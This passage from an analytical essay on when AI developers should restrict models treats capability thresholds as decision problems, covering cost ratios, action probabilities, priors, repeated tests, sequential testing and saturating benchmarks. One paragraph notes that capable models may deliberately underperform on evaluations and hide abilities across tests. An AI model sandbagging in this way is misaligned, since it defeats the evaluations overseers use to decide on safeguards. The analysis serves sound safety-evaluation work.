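Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, give the same formula for software that sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Pauker and Kassirer worked out a version for medicine, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*. In their version, a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. *Piloting a new method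 to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes the two extremes. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before they use it.

By the same reasoning, a developer should set a different action probability for each safeguard. Keeping better logs of a model's work takes little effort and may be worthwhile at a probability of 1%, while a long pause in development might be justified only at 30% or more.

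Any decision rule implies a judgment about how bad one error is relative to the other, even if nobody has stated it. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, points out that a 50% cutoff makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. A developer that restricts whenever the upper limit of a 95% range passes the threshold is in effect restricting whenever the chance of being above the threshold exceeds 2.5%, which implies that a false negative is 39 times as bad as a false positive. There was a roughly 40% chance that Anthropic's research speed-up was above 2, so treating the threshold as met had the lower expected loss unless a false positive would have been at least two-thirds as bad as a false negative.

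Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same uncertainty twice, which is easy to do when people define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous ability, the ability has a 10% chance of leading to a harm that costs 900 units, and a false alarm costs 10. The expected cost of missing the ability is 90, so p* is 10%, and the developer should restrict the model because 30% is higher. If the developer instead defines "above the threshold" as "would cause the harm", the probability is 3%, but a miss costs the full 900 and p* is about 1%, so the developer should still restrict the model. Comparing the 3% with the 10% would count the harm's 10% chance twice and wrongly clear the model.

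### Choosing which claim must be disproved

Neyman-Pearson testing, the method behind most significance tests, controls error rates without accounting for how harmful each error is. The tester picks one of the two errors, limits its rate to a fixed value, usually 5%, and then makes the other error as rare as possible. The choice of error also determines the null hypothesis, which is the claim that stands until the evidence disproves it.

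The choice of null hypothesis can reverse the verdict on the same data. In the earlier example of 20 tasks and a 50% success threshold, the null hypothesis was that the model is below the threshold, and the evaluator needed at least 15 passes to reject it. If the developer instead has to disprove that its model is at or above the threshold, it can do so only if the model passes five tasks or fewer. A model that passed ten tasks would therefore count as below the threshold under the first rule and at or above it under the second. The second rule would clear a model with a true rate of 50% only 2% of the time, but it would also fail to clear a model with a true rate of 30% about 58% of the time.

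The usual advice is to limit the rate of the worse error. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) limits the rate of missed cancers in diagnosis because a false alarm leads only to anxiety and extra medical costs. The other error can then become very common. In a medical example from *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015), a method that limited misses missed 3.8% of diseased cases but wrongly flagged 76.1% of healthy ones. An ordinary method missed 30.8% and wrongly flagged 15.0%. If diseased and healthy cases were equally common, the method that limited misses would do less total harm whenever a miss was more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm.

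Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, objects that Neyman-Pearson testing does not account for the loss each error causes. It also performs badly near the boundary, where limiting the rate of one error to 5% lets the rate of the other approach 95%. Manski prefers to compare decision rules by their regret, the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it causes. One option is to choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

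For a capability threshold with fixed costs, this criterion again gives the action probability, p*. The worst cases are models very close to the threshold. If such a model is just above it, the regret is C_FN times the chance that the test clears the model. If it is just below, the regret is C_FP times the chance that the test doesn't. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, which requires the test to clear a borderline model with probability C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN) = p*. A developer that refuses to guess the probability that its model is dangerous can still use the cost ratio, by making p* the limit on the false-negative rate. The customary 5% limit corresponds to a cost ratio of 19 to 1. At 9 to 1 the limit is 10%, and the developer could clear a model that passed six of the 20 tasks.

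The central estimate does well when the two errors are equally harmful. Manski and Tetenov compared common significance tests with choosing whichever medical treatment had the better average result in a trial. The simple rule's worst-case regret was always much closer to the best possible than the tests' was. Their comparison assumed that choosing the worse treatment did the same harm whichever treatment it was, so the result doesn't support using the central estimate when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

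*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) allows a third verdict, "undecided", which can reduce both kinds of error but leaves some cases unclassified. That works for a researcher who can set a case aside, but a developer who reaches an undecided verdict still has a model that is either restricted or not. As Cressie remarks, making no decision also has consequences.

### How width moves the trigger

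The action probability can be turned into a trigger, the central estimate at which restricting becomes the cheaper choice. Suppose a developer's belief about a model's time horizon is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the horizon follows a normal curve. The belief has a median M and a spread s, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If the threshold is T, the probability that the horizon is above it is Φ(ln(M/T)/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. This probability exceeds p* when

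M > T × exp(s × z)

where z is the point on the normal curve with a share p* below it. For an action probability of 10%, z is −1.28.

If the threshold is 40 hours and the developer's 95% range is a factor of two in each direction, s is ln 2/1.96, or about 0.35, and the trigger is about 25 hours. If the range is as wide as 5 to 66 hours, roughly METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, s is 0.66 and the trigger is about 17 hours.

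| Cost of a false negative : cost of a false positive | Action probability | Trigger, range a factor of 2 each way | Trigger, range as wide as 5 to 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 90% | 63 h | 93 h |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 40 h | 40 h |
| 3 : 1 | 25% | 32 h | 26 h |
| 9 : 1 | 10% | 25 h | 17 h |
| 99 : 1 | 1% | 18 h | 9 h |

If false negatives and false positives are equally bad, the width of the uncertainty doesn't move the trigger, because the model is more likely than not to be above the threshold exactly when the median estimate is above it. Wider uncertainty lowers the trigger if false negatives are worse and raises it if false positives are worse. At METR's November 2026 growth rate, lowering the trigger from 25 hours to 17 brings the decision forward by about two months.

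Economists found the same pattern in forecasting. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, consider a forecaster who loses *a* for each unit of underestimate and *b* for each unit of overestimate. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the best forecast is the mean plus σ × Φ⁻¹(*a*/(*a* + *b*)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. On a logarithmic scale, this forecast passes the threshold at exactly the trigger above. Diebold (2014), in *prelude to mind blowing result*, explains that the adjustment grows with the variance because large errors become more likely, including those in the direction the forecaster most wants to avoid.

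Cressie applies the idea to floods. An Australian insurance executive said in 2022 that about 3% of the money spent on such disasters goes to prevention and 97% to cleanup. Cressie suggests that officials deciding whether to evacuate could therefore plan for the 97th percentile of the predicted river height, which means evacuating when the chance of flooding passes 3%. The figures are only illustrative, because shares of past spending don't measure the costs of evacuating needlessly or of failing to evacuate before a flood.

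The lognormal curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends much further above the 12-hour estimate than below it. The upper half of the interval corresponds to a spread of about 0.87. With that spread, the trigger at 9 to 1 falls to about 13 hours, just above the model's estimate. This matters for the strongest models in general, because as a suite saturates, the trigger falls while their estimates rise.

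### When a bigger miss does more harm

Missing a model with a 200-hour horizon would probably be worse than missing one with a 41-hour horizon, though the analysis so far has treated all false negatives as equally bad. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect the stakes of individual decisions to rise if automation speeds up research, because a decision to build the next model could then produce a much larger jump in ability than it does today.

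The expected harm then differs from the harm at the best estimate. If harm is proportional to the square of the horizon, its average under a lognormal belief with best estimate M and spread s is M² × exp(2s²) rather than M². The expected harm is therefore about 1.3 times the harm at the best estimate when the spread is 0.35, and about 2.4 times when it is 0.66, because the long possible horizons add more to the average than the short ones take away. Cressie points out more generally that predicting a curved function of an uncertain quantity takes more than applying the function to the best estimate.

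If a miss does more harm at longer time horizons, the trigger falls further, especially when the uncertainty is wide. Suppose a miss at the 40-hour threshold is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the harm from a miss rises with the square of the horizon. The trigger then falls from 25 hours to about 24 with the narrower range, and from 17 hours to about 14 with the wider one. Even if a miss at the threshold is no worse than a false alarm, the trigger is T × exp(−s²), or about 26 hours with the wider range, instead of the 40 hours it would be if the harm didn't grow. The square is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how harm depends on the time horizon.

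Some regulators limit severe accidents more strictly than expected harm requires. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a Dutch nuclear rule that allows a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident killing ten people, but only one in a billion for an accident killing 1,000. A rule based on expected deaths alone would allow one in ten million for the larger accident. Koessler and colleagues recommend a "margin of safety" that grows with how severe and irreversible the harm is. A lower trigger is a margin of this kind, but the formula also makes the margin depend on how good the measurement is.

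### Why an interval is not a probability

The spread s in the formula describes what the developer believes, while METR's intervals describe a procedure. The definition of a confidence interval doesn't imply that a model whose 95% interval has an upper limit of 66 hours has a 2.5% chance of being above 66. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes Jerzy Neyman, who invented the method, as saying that the true value "obviously" does not have a 95% probability of lying within a particular interval.

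Morey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ten-metre submarine that has a rescue hatch in the middle. Rescuers can't see the submarine, but two bubbles rise from random points along its length. The hatch lies between the bubbles half the time, so the stretch between them is a 50% confidence interval. If the bubbles are nine metres apart, the hatch is certain to be between them. If they are one metre apart and the rescuers have no other clue, the chance is one in nine. The narrow interval comes from the less informative pair of bubbles. The zero-width interval for an agent that passes all 20 tasks is similarly misleading.

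To get a probability, the developer needs a prior, a belief about the horizon from before the test. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* makes the same point in its list of common misreadings. The statistician Arthur Bowley raised it as soon as Neyman presented the theory, asking whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick". The misreading is still common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on the subject, found it in every group researchers had examined, including experienced and highly educated people.

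Reading s from a published interval is still a reasonable start. If errors on the logarithmic scale are roughly normal, and the developer initially considers all horizons equally plausible on that scale, the confidence interval is the same as the developer's range of belief. But the interval leaves out errors that affect the whole suite, such as test tasks being tidier than real work. A developer that accounts for these may need a wider range or a different median. METR treated its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as about this uncertain in its January 2026 note, where Thomas Kwa wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

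### What the trend adds and what it can hide

Most developers start with some idea of a new model's ability, because they know how fast earlier models improved. Using that trend as a prior narrows the range of abilities they consider plausible, which brings the trigger closer to the threshold.

Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of 15 hours, give or take a factor of two, and the test gives an estimate of 40 hours with a spread of 0.66. The developer should average the two figures on a logarithmic scale, weighting each by the inverse of its squared spread, which gives the trend 78% of the weight and the test 22%. The combined median is about 19 hours, and the combined spread is 0.31, smaller than that of either source. The probability that the true horizon exceeds a 40-hour threshold is then under 1%, compared with 50% from the test alone.

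This prior properly corrects for a lucky result if progress is smooth, but it hides the jump if the model really has leapt ahead. In this example, the measured horizon would have to reach about 200 hours before a developer with a 9 to 1 cost ratio restricted the model. A normal curve around the trend treats large departures as almost impossible, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that capabilities can emerge abruptly, a possibility that is no longer merely theoretical after Claude Mythos Preview.

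A better prior would include a chance of a jump. Suppose the developer assigns a 10% chance to a fourfold jump, which would put the new model at about 60 hours instead of 15. After the same test result, the chance that a jump has happened rises to about 18%, and the probability that the model is above the threshold is about 16%. That is enough to justify restricting the model if failing to restrict one above the threshold is nine times as bad as restricting one below it. The decision depends on how plausible a jump seemed before the test, and there are too few past jumps to estimate that probability reliably.

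The trend and the new result also share a source of error if METR measured the earlier models on the same tasks, because a mistake in the human completion times would affect both. Combining them as if they were independent would make the resulting uncertainty range too narrow.

### Restriction by vagueness

One objection to this approach is that any model would exceed the trigger if the test were imprecise enough. With a spread of 2, meaning a 95% range of a factor of 50 in each direction, the trigger for a 40-hour threshold at 9 to 1 is only about three hours. Koessler and colleagues raised a related concern in 2024, warning that capability thresholds could be too strict because companies seemed to set them by whether a model could possibly cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that harm was.

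The spread describes the developer's belief rather than the test, which partly answers the objection. An uninformative test leaves the developer with its prior. In the earlier example, the trend alone implies a 0.3% chance that the model is above 40 hours, which gives no reason to restrict it. The objection is more serious when the prior is also vague, as it would be for a new kind of model with no useful predecessors. But then the developer doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, and it seems right for that uncertainty to count toward restricting it.

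*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises a deeper problem with precautionary rules of this kind. In discussing whether to protect AI systems that have a significant probability of being sentient, it argues that the probability can itself be so uncertain that nobody can be confident which side of the cutoff a system is on. This matters less to a developer that minimises expected loss. If it thinks the chance that a system is above the threshold is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, it should act as if the chance were 15%. The problem remains for anyone who can't assign even those weights. Manski's worst-case criteria are meant for that situation, but they require a list of the possibilities and the loss in each.

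Vagueness also makes it harder to hold a company to its policy. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. p* alone doesn't meet that standard, because two evaluators could agree on an action probability and still disagree about the prior. Even with p* set, a company could lower its estimated probability just by claiming a narrower range. Koessler and colleagues worry that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and they suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

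### Guessed costs and extreme harms

The cost ratio is the weakest input. Feng and colleagues note that the costs are unknown in most applications and can be difficult or even "immoral" to assign. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* adds that people may not agree on them. For AI, even the sign of the cost is unsettled, since Chan and colleagues think it unclear whether faster AI research would be good or bad overall. Other industries don't offer a standard to copy either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

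Whatever a developer decides implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if the developer never chooses one. It can work backwards to find the ratio at which its decision would change. For a model with a median of 12 hours, a spread of 0.66 and a threshold of 40 hours, the probability of being above the threshold is about 3.4%, so restricting is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 28 times as bad as a false alarm. With the longer upper tail of METR's interval, the probability is about 8% and the break-even ratio is 11. People who can't quantify either harm may still be able to judge whether a miss is more than 28 times as bad. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tests a similar approach with doctors, who weigh the two harms intuitively.

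The people who choose the ratio may not bear the harm from errors. If a company would suffer only a tenth of the harm from a false negative but all of the harm from a false positive, a ratio of 9 to 1 for society becomes 0.9 to 1 for the company. The probability at which the company would act then rises from 10% to 53%. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

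Another difficulty is that harms as large as human extinction can make C_FN so large that p* is practically zero, and the developer should then restrict every model, whatever the tests show. The tail of the developer's belief about the horizon can have the same effect. If that belief is lognormal, the expected harm is finite when harm grows as any fixed power of the horizon, but infinite when harm grows exponentially. Cressie requires the expected loss to exist before anyone uses it to decide, and rejects minimising the worst possible loss instead because that ignores how likely each outcome is.

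Counting only the harm that a restriction would prevent makes the numbers less extreme. Suppose a catastrophe would be a million times as harmful as a false alarm, but restricting one model that is above the threshold would lower the chance of the catastrophe by only one in 100,000. C_FN is then ten times C_FP, and p* is about 9%. The calculation stays finite, but it now depends on the one-in-100,000 figure, which nobody can measure. If plausible values of that figure lead to opposite decisions, the formula can't settle whether to restrict the model. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to inform such decisions but not to determine them, which seems right for harms of this size.

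Other proposals avoid estimating harm where they can. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases its thresholds for misuse, such as cyberattacks, on expected harm, though many of its inputs are still guesses to be replaced by expert estimates. It proposes a simpler threshold for automated AI research, based on how much AI progress has sped up. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends that governments prepare for many possible futures instead of only the most likely one. That is sensible for general preparations, such as emergency plans, which are useful whether or not a particular model is above the threshold. It helps less with an expensive restriction on one model, because someone has to decide whether the danger is likely enough to justify it.

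### When false alarms compound

The case for caution is weaker if the harm from a false alarm also grows with time. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the harms from misjudging a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to extinction. Countries that wrongly halt give up economic, medical and scientific benefits, and they may fall behind countries that ignore the treaty, including militarily, by a margin that can grow.

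Such losses belong in C_FP. If falling behind raised C_FP ninefold, a 9 to 1 ratio of C_FN to C_FP would become 1 to 1, and the trigger would return to 40 hours however wide the range. C_FP could even exceed C_FN if restricting a careful developer let a reckless one take the lead. Chan and colleagues point out that slowing automated research might also delay protection, because such research could speed up defences and safety work as well as dangerous abilities. They warn that rapid progress could push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

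These arguments are strongest against broad, lasting restrictions. Better security for a model's files doesn't stop a company from doing research, so a company that adds it because of a false alarm is unlikely to fall behind its competitors. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* notes that the usual version of the precautionary principle in that debate calls only for fairly cheap measures, but it also acknowledges that such measures may fall well short of what is needed if the worry turns out to be true. A developer that restricts a dangerous model too lightly still allows some of the harm that a false negative would cause.

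## Measuring more, testing again or acting first

A developer that can't tell whether a model is above a capability threshold may want to test it again before deciding. The delay matters little if the harm from a missed capability stays about the same from month to month, but it can be serious if the harm keeps growing.

### When one miss follows another

Suppose a model is above the threshold and each test misses this with probability q. The first miss allows one unit of harm before the next test, the second allows two more units, the third four more, and so on. The model gets through n tests in a row undetected with probability q^n, so the expected harm is

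q + 2q² + 4q³ + ... = q/(1 − 2q)

Each term is 2q times the one before it, so the sum is finite only if q is below 50%. Without the doubling, the expected harm would be q + q² + q³ + ..., or q/(1 − q). The same formula gives the expected harm from false alarms if each test wrongly keeps a safe model restricted with probability q and each interval of restriction counts as one unit of harm. The last column of the table assumes that the harm stops after ten intervals, when the total has reached 1,023 units.

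| Chance of error at each test (q) | Steady cost | Harm that doubles between tests | Doubling harm with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1 | unbounded | 5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | unbounded | 16 |

Noisy tests therefore change the relative damage of a miss and a false alarm as well as the estimate. If the two do equal damage in the first interval, a miss does 1.5 times as much damage overall as a false alarm when q is 25%, and three times as much when q is 40%. Over the same rise in q, the action probability, above which restricting the model does less expected damage than leaving it unrestricted, falls from 40% to 25%. A developer that expects its next test to be poor has a reason to restrict the model now.

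The unbounded average comes from rare, very long runs of misses. With q at 50%, the first test catches half of all dangerous models, and only about one in 1,000 gets past ten tests. Real harm eventually reaches a ceiling, because computing power runs short, people notice the damage without a test, or there is nothing left to lose. The height of that ceiling hardly matters when q is below 50%, but expected harm depends heavily on it when q is above 50%. At q = 60%, moving the ceiling from ten intervals to 20 raises the expected harm from 16 units to 112.

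The model also assumes that harm doubles in exactly the time between tests, that detection ends the harm at once, and that q never changes. Testing more often would help. If harm doubled every four months and the developer tested every month, harm would grow by only 19% between tests, and the expected total would be finite for any q below 84%. An AI model's successors may also be easier to catch because they are further above the threshold.

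Nobody has measured how fast the harm would grow. Cotra argues that faster AI research could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But as the easy ideas run out, the boost from AI has to keep increasing just to keep progress at its new pace.

The weakest assumption is that repeated tests err independently. A second test on the same suite has new random variation within runs, but it repeats any error from the choice of tasks, the scaffold or the scoring. Suppose half of all suites would miss a given model 10% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, for an average of 40%. If every test used a freshly chosen suite, the expected harm with the ten-interval ceiling would be 1.8 units. If the developer keeps using the first suite it picked, the expected harm is about 24 units, nearly all of it from the suites with the 70% miss rate.

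Deliberate underperformance would make misses even more correlated, because a model that hides an ability in one test will probably hide it in the next. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations, and describes better automated monitors for catching this. A developer needs new tasks, and preferably a different evaluator, to make repeated tests close to independent.

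### What a better answer is worth

The value of information is the amount by which a test lowers the expected cost of a decision. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being above the threshold, a false negative costs $90 million, and a false positive, meaning a needless restriction, costs $10 million. Restricting the model has an expected cost of 0.7 × $10 million = $7 million, and not restricting it has an expected cost of 0.3 × $90 million = $27 million, so the developer should restrict it if it learns nothing more. A perfect test would reduce the expected cost to zero, so the developer should pay no more than $7 million for one.

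An imperfect test is worth less, and it is worth nothing if neither result would change the decision.

| Chance of error, in either direction | Chance of being above the threshold after a reassuring result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 20% | 9.7% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.36 |
| 5% | 2.2% | 0.53 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.70 |

With these costs the action probability is 10%. A test that is wrong a quarter of the time can't reduce the chance that the model is above the threshold to less than 10%, so the developer would restrict the model whatever the result. The earlier 20-task test, which detects a model with a 70% success rate only 42% of the time, has the same problem, since a reassuring result would still leave that chance at about 20%. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% is worth far more than cutting it from 25% to 20%, so a modest improvement to a poor test may not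 be worth the money.

A test is most valuable when the developer is close to indifferent between its two choices. If the model has a 10% chance of being above the threshold, both choices have an expected loss of 0.9 units, and perfect knowledge is worth 0.9 units. If the chance is 1%, perfect knowledge is worth only 0.09 units.

These figures assume the test is instant. In practice it takes time, and the developer has to choose whether to restrict the model while waiting for the result. Suppose the losses of 9 and 1 apply to the first interval, the harm then doubles each interval, and the loss from a needless restriction stays at 1. If a perfect measurement takes three intervals, restricting the model in the meantime has an expected loss of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 units, compared with 2.7 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 18.9 for leaving it unrestricted.

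The provisional choice is thus worth 16.8 units. Once made, the measurement saves 0.7 units per interval by letting the developer lift a restriction it would otherwise have kept. Those savings would take 24 intervals to add up to the 16.8 units gained by restricting first.

Acting first isn't always right. If a miss did only one unit of harm in the first interval, the loss from leaving the model unrestricted would be 0.3 units over one interval and 0.9 over two, compared with 0.7 and 1.4 from restricting it. The losses would be equal over three intervals, so restricting would be better only if the measurement took longer than that.

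How long a measurement takes therefore matters a lot. METR's standard evaluation takes one to two weeks, and its assessment of Anthropic took eleven. About nine months passed between METR's warning that the old suite was nearly saturated and its first results from much longer tasks. If harm doubled every 3.6 months, as time horizons have, it would grow by 9% in two weeks, 63% in eleven weeks and nearly sixfold in nine months. A developer can reasonably wait for a routine test, but waiting for someone to build a new suite is much riskier.

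### What a narrower interval costs

Running the agent is the quick part of an evaluation. METR expects its roughly 1,000 runs to take about a day in theory, but restarts, repairs to faulty tasks and manual review add more days. Timing humans on the tasks takes far more work. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of expert work, which is more than a year and a half for one full-time employee.

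The next table compares ways of spending more on measurement. It starts from the earlier example of 31 long tasks with six runs each, and again assumes independent tasks, the split agent's pattern of results and a slope of 0.6.

| Design | 95% interval for the success rate | Error in the time horizon, each way | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 tasks, 6 runs each | ±15.0 points | factor of 2.8 | none |
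| 31 tasks, 12 runs each | ±14.7 points | factor of 2.7 | 186 runs |
| 81 tasks, 6 runs each | ±9.3 points | factor of 1.9 | 300 runs, 50 new tasks and up to 3,200 expert hours |

Doubling the number of runs barely narrows the error bars, because the error from the choice of tasks remains. Extra runs also can't remove the estimate's dependence on modelling choices, which METR found was increasing as the task suite saturated. Adding new tasks helps a good deal, but only if they are hard enough.

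A developer might save much of the expert time. Timing every new task twice would barely narrow the intervals, since ErnestScribbler found that noise in the human times adds little to their width. An error shared by all the times is the greater danger. Timing 10 of the 50 tasks, chosen at random, would take 640 hours and would probably reveal a large shared error, though not a small one.

Paired comparison takes less work because it needs no human completion times. Running the new model and an earlier, cleared one on the same tasks also cancels some of the error from the choice of tasks, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates. With 31 tasks and six runs each, the interval for the difference between two models would be about ±21 percentage points if they attempted different tasks. If they attempted the same tasks, it would be about ±9 points if their true success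 rates on those tasks had a correlation of 0.9, and ±15 if the correlation were 0.5. METR expects pairing to help only a little, so the lower correlation is probably more realistic for many pairs of models.

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also hide a slow rise. If each model is five points better than the last and the test can't reliably detect a difference of less than nine, the developer may clear four models in a row while the success rate climbs by 20 points. The developer should therefore compare every new model with the same original one, until the original fails so many of the tasks that the comparison is no longer useful.

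### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

An evaluator can decide how many tasks to run as the results come in. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester weighs the evidence after every result and stops when the evidence passes either of two bounds. Medical researchers use related methods to end clinical trials early, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adapts the approach to comparing and ranking AI models.

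Suppose an agent with a 70% success rate is above the threshold and one with a 30% rate is safely below it. A pass is 7/3 times as likely from the first agent as from the second, and a failure is 3/7 times as likely. The evaluator multiplies these ratios together as results come in and compares the product with Wald's two bounds. The upper bound is (1 − β)/α and the lower bound is β/(1 − α), where α and β are the false-positive and false-negative rates the evaluator will accept.

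If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the evaluator might set α at 10% and β at 1%. The bounds are then 9.9 and 1/90. Since a pass and a failure cancel out, the evaluator flags the model when passes lead failures by three and clears it when failures lead passes by six.

This rule flags the weaker agent about 8% of the time and clears the stronger one 0.6% of the time. It takes an average of seven tasks for the stronger agent and 13 for the weaker one, while a test with a fixed number of tasks would need 21 to keep both errors within the same limits. The saving is smallest for agents in between. An agent with a 50% success rate needs 18 tasks on average, and about one time in six the evaluator would still be undecided after 31. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) likewise finds that the savings of sequential methods depend on difficulty.

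The evaluator has to set the stopping rule when designing the evaluation. If they run an ordinary 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the risk of a false finding rises to about 14%. Wald's calculation also assumes that tasks are independent, so the evaluator should draw them in random order and not count several tasks from the same family as separate evidence.

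Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI agents. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses Wald's sequential test to check whether a change to an agent has made it worse, with "inconclusive" as a third verdict. Checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each, at $5–15 per run, would cost $25,000–75,000. In experiments with five models, the sequential test cut the number of runs by 78%. The 7,605 runs in those experiments cost $227 in total, or about three cents each, so the tasks were much smaller than those in an autonomy test.

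Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, combine early stopping with paired comparison. They study programs that propose edited versions of themselves, test those versions against the current one and keep at most one. Their method reads the results in random order and controls the chance of a wrong verdict whenever it stops. In six recorded series, in which a small Qwen model rewrote its own instructions, the method read 19.4% of the scores on average before reaching a verdict, and no verdict was wrong. The figure is that low partly because the method reuses scores from earlier rounds. The guarantee covers only the fixed set of tasks, so it wouldn't support a claim about other autonomy tasks.

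Other methods save time within a run. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to an agent's steps to judge whether the run will succeed, and *EarlyEval* (2026) stops a run early and predicts its outcome. Relying on such predictions is risky in a search for rare dangerous successes, because they may miss an agent that recovers from a bad start.

None of these works addresses a capability threshold, but Wald's test would suit one. The developer could restrict the model at the start and lift the restriction only if the evidence passes the lower bound, so an undecided test would leave the safeguards in place. The savings would probably be limited, however. *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (2026) points out that someone has to build the tests before a sequential method can choose among them, and that this one-time cost applies even to rarely used tests. The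 main expense of long autonomy tasks is building and timing them.

### When tests stop setting an upper limit

All of this requires tasks that the strongest models fail. New suites cost more than old ones and take months to build, so models may become too capable for a suite before it is ready. If AI progress continues at its early-2026 pace, by mid-2027 there may be no benchmark from 2026 or earlier that can rule out dangerous abilities in the strongest models.

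This hasn't fully happened. In November, Kinniment and colleagues could still measure the strongest public models by using harder tasks. Judgment is harder to track, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

If a model is above the threshold, an accurate test won't put an upper limit below it, however hard the tasks are. A developer whose tests no longer show that its model is below the threshold has to work out whether the tests have become too easy or the model has become dangerous, and the model passes nearly everything in both cases.

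Evaluators could use real unsolved problems, which don't run out as quickly. But each can be used only once, because its solution may end up in later models' training data. To compare several models fairly, evaluators would have to give them all the same new problems at the same time.

Trials with people measure the effect on research more directly. METR ran randomised trials of how much AI speeds up software developers, but its *Progress Report* says the method is no longer reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or left out tasks because they expected AI to speed them up. If AI halved the time for half of a developer's tasks and had no effect on the rest, a trial that included only the other tasks would show no speedup. Many developers also run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures their output.

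METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a different design, in which everyone does the same task with a randomly assigned AI model. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A fixed task stops people from leaving out the work where AI helps most. But with only one task, the trial can't show how the speed-up varies between tasks, and it measures the gain over an older model rather than over working without AI.

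Companies can also study their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agent use, how researchers spend their time, experiments, code changes and the company's own capability index. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

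This evidence comes from real work, but the task lengths are estimates, and employees may change which jobs they give to agents as the agents improve. If they hand over harder jobs, progress would look slower than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks are the misleading measure, and that the gap between forecasts and company data has been growing. The disagreement over 80% horizons is more than thirtyfold, which is wider than METR's widest interval, so the choice of evidence can matter more than any number of extra runs.

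Forecasts are less independent of measurements than they look. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Before METR's assessment of Anthropic, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts because of METR's estimate, so a developer that treated the new forecasts as support for that estimate would be counting the same evidence twice.

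Combining substitute measures helps if their errors differ. Three independent measures that each miss a dangerous model 40% of the time would all miss it only 6.4% of the time. But if each wrongly flags a safe model 20% of the time, a developer that restricts a model whenever any measure flags it will restrict 49% of safe models. That error rate could be acceptable if the restriction is better logging or security, which the developer can remove later, but it would be a serious drawback if the restriction is a long pause in research.
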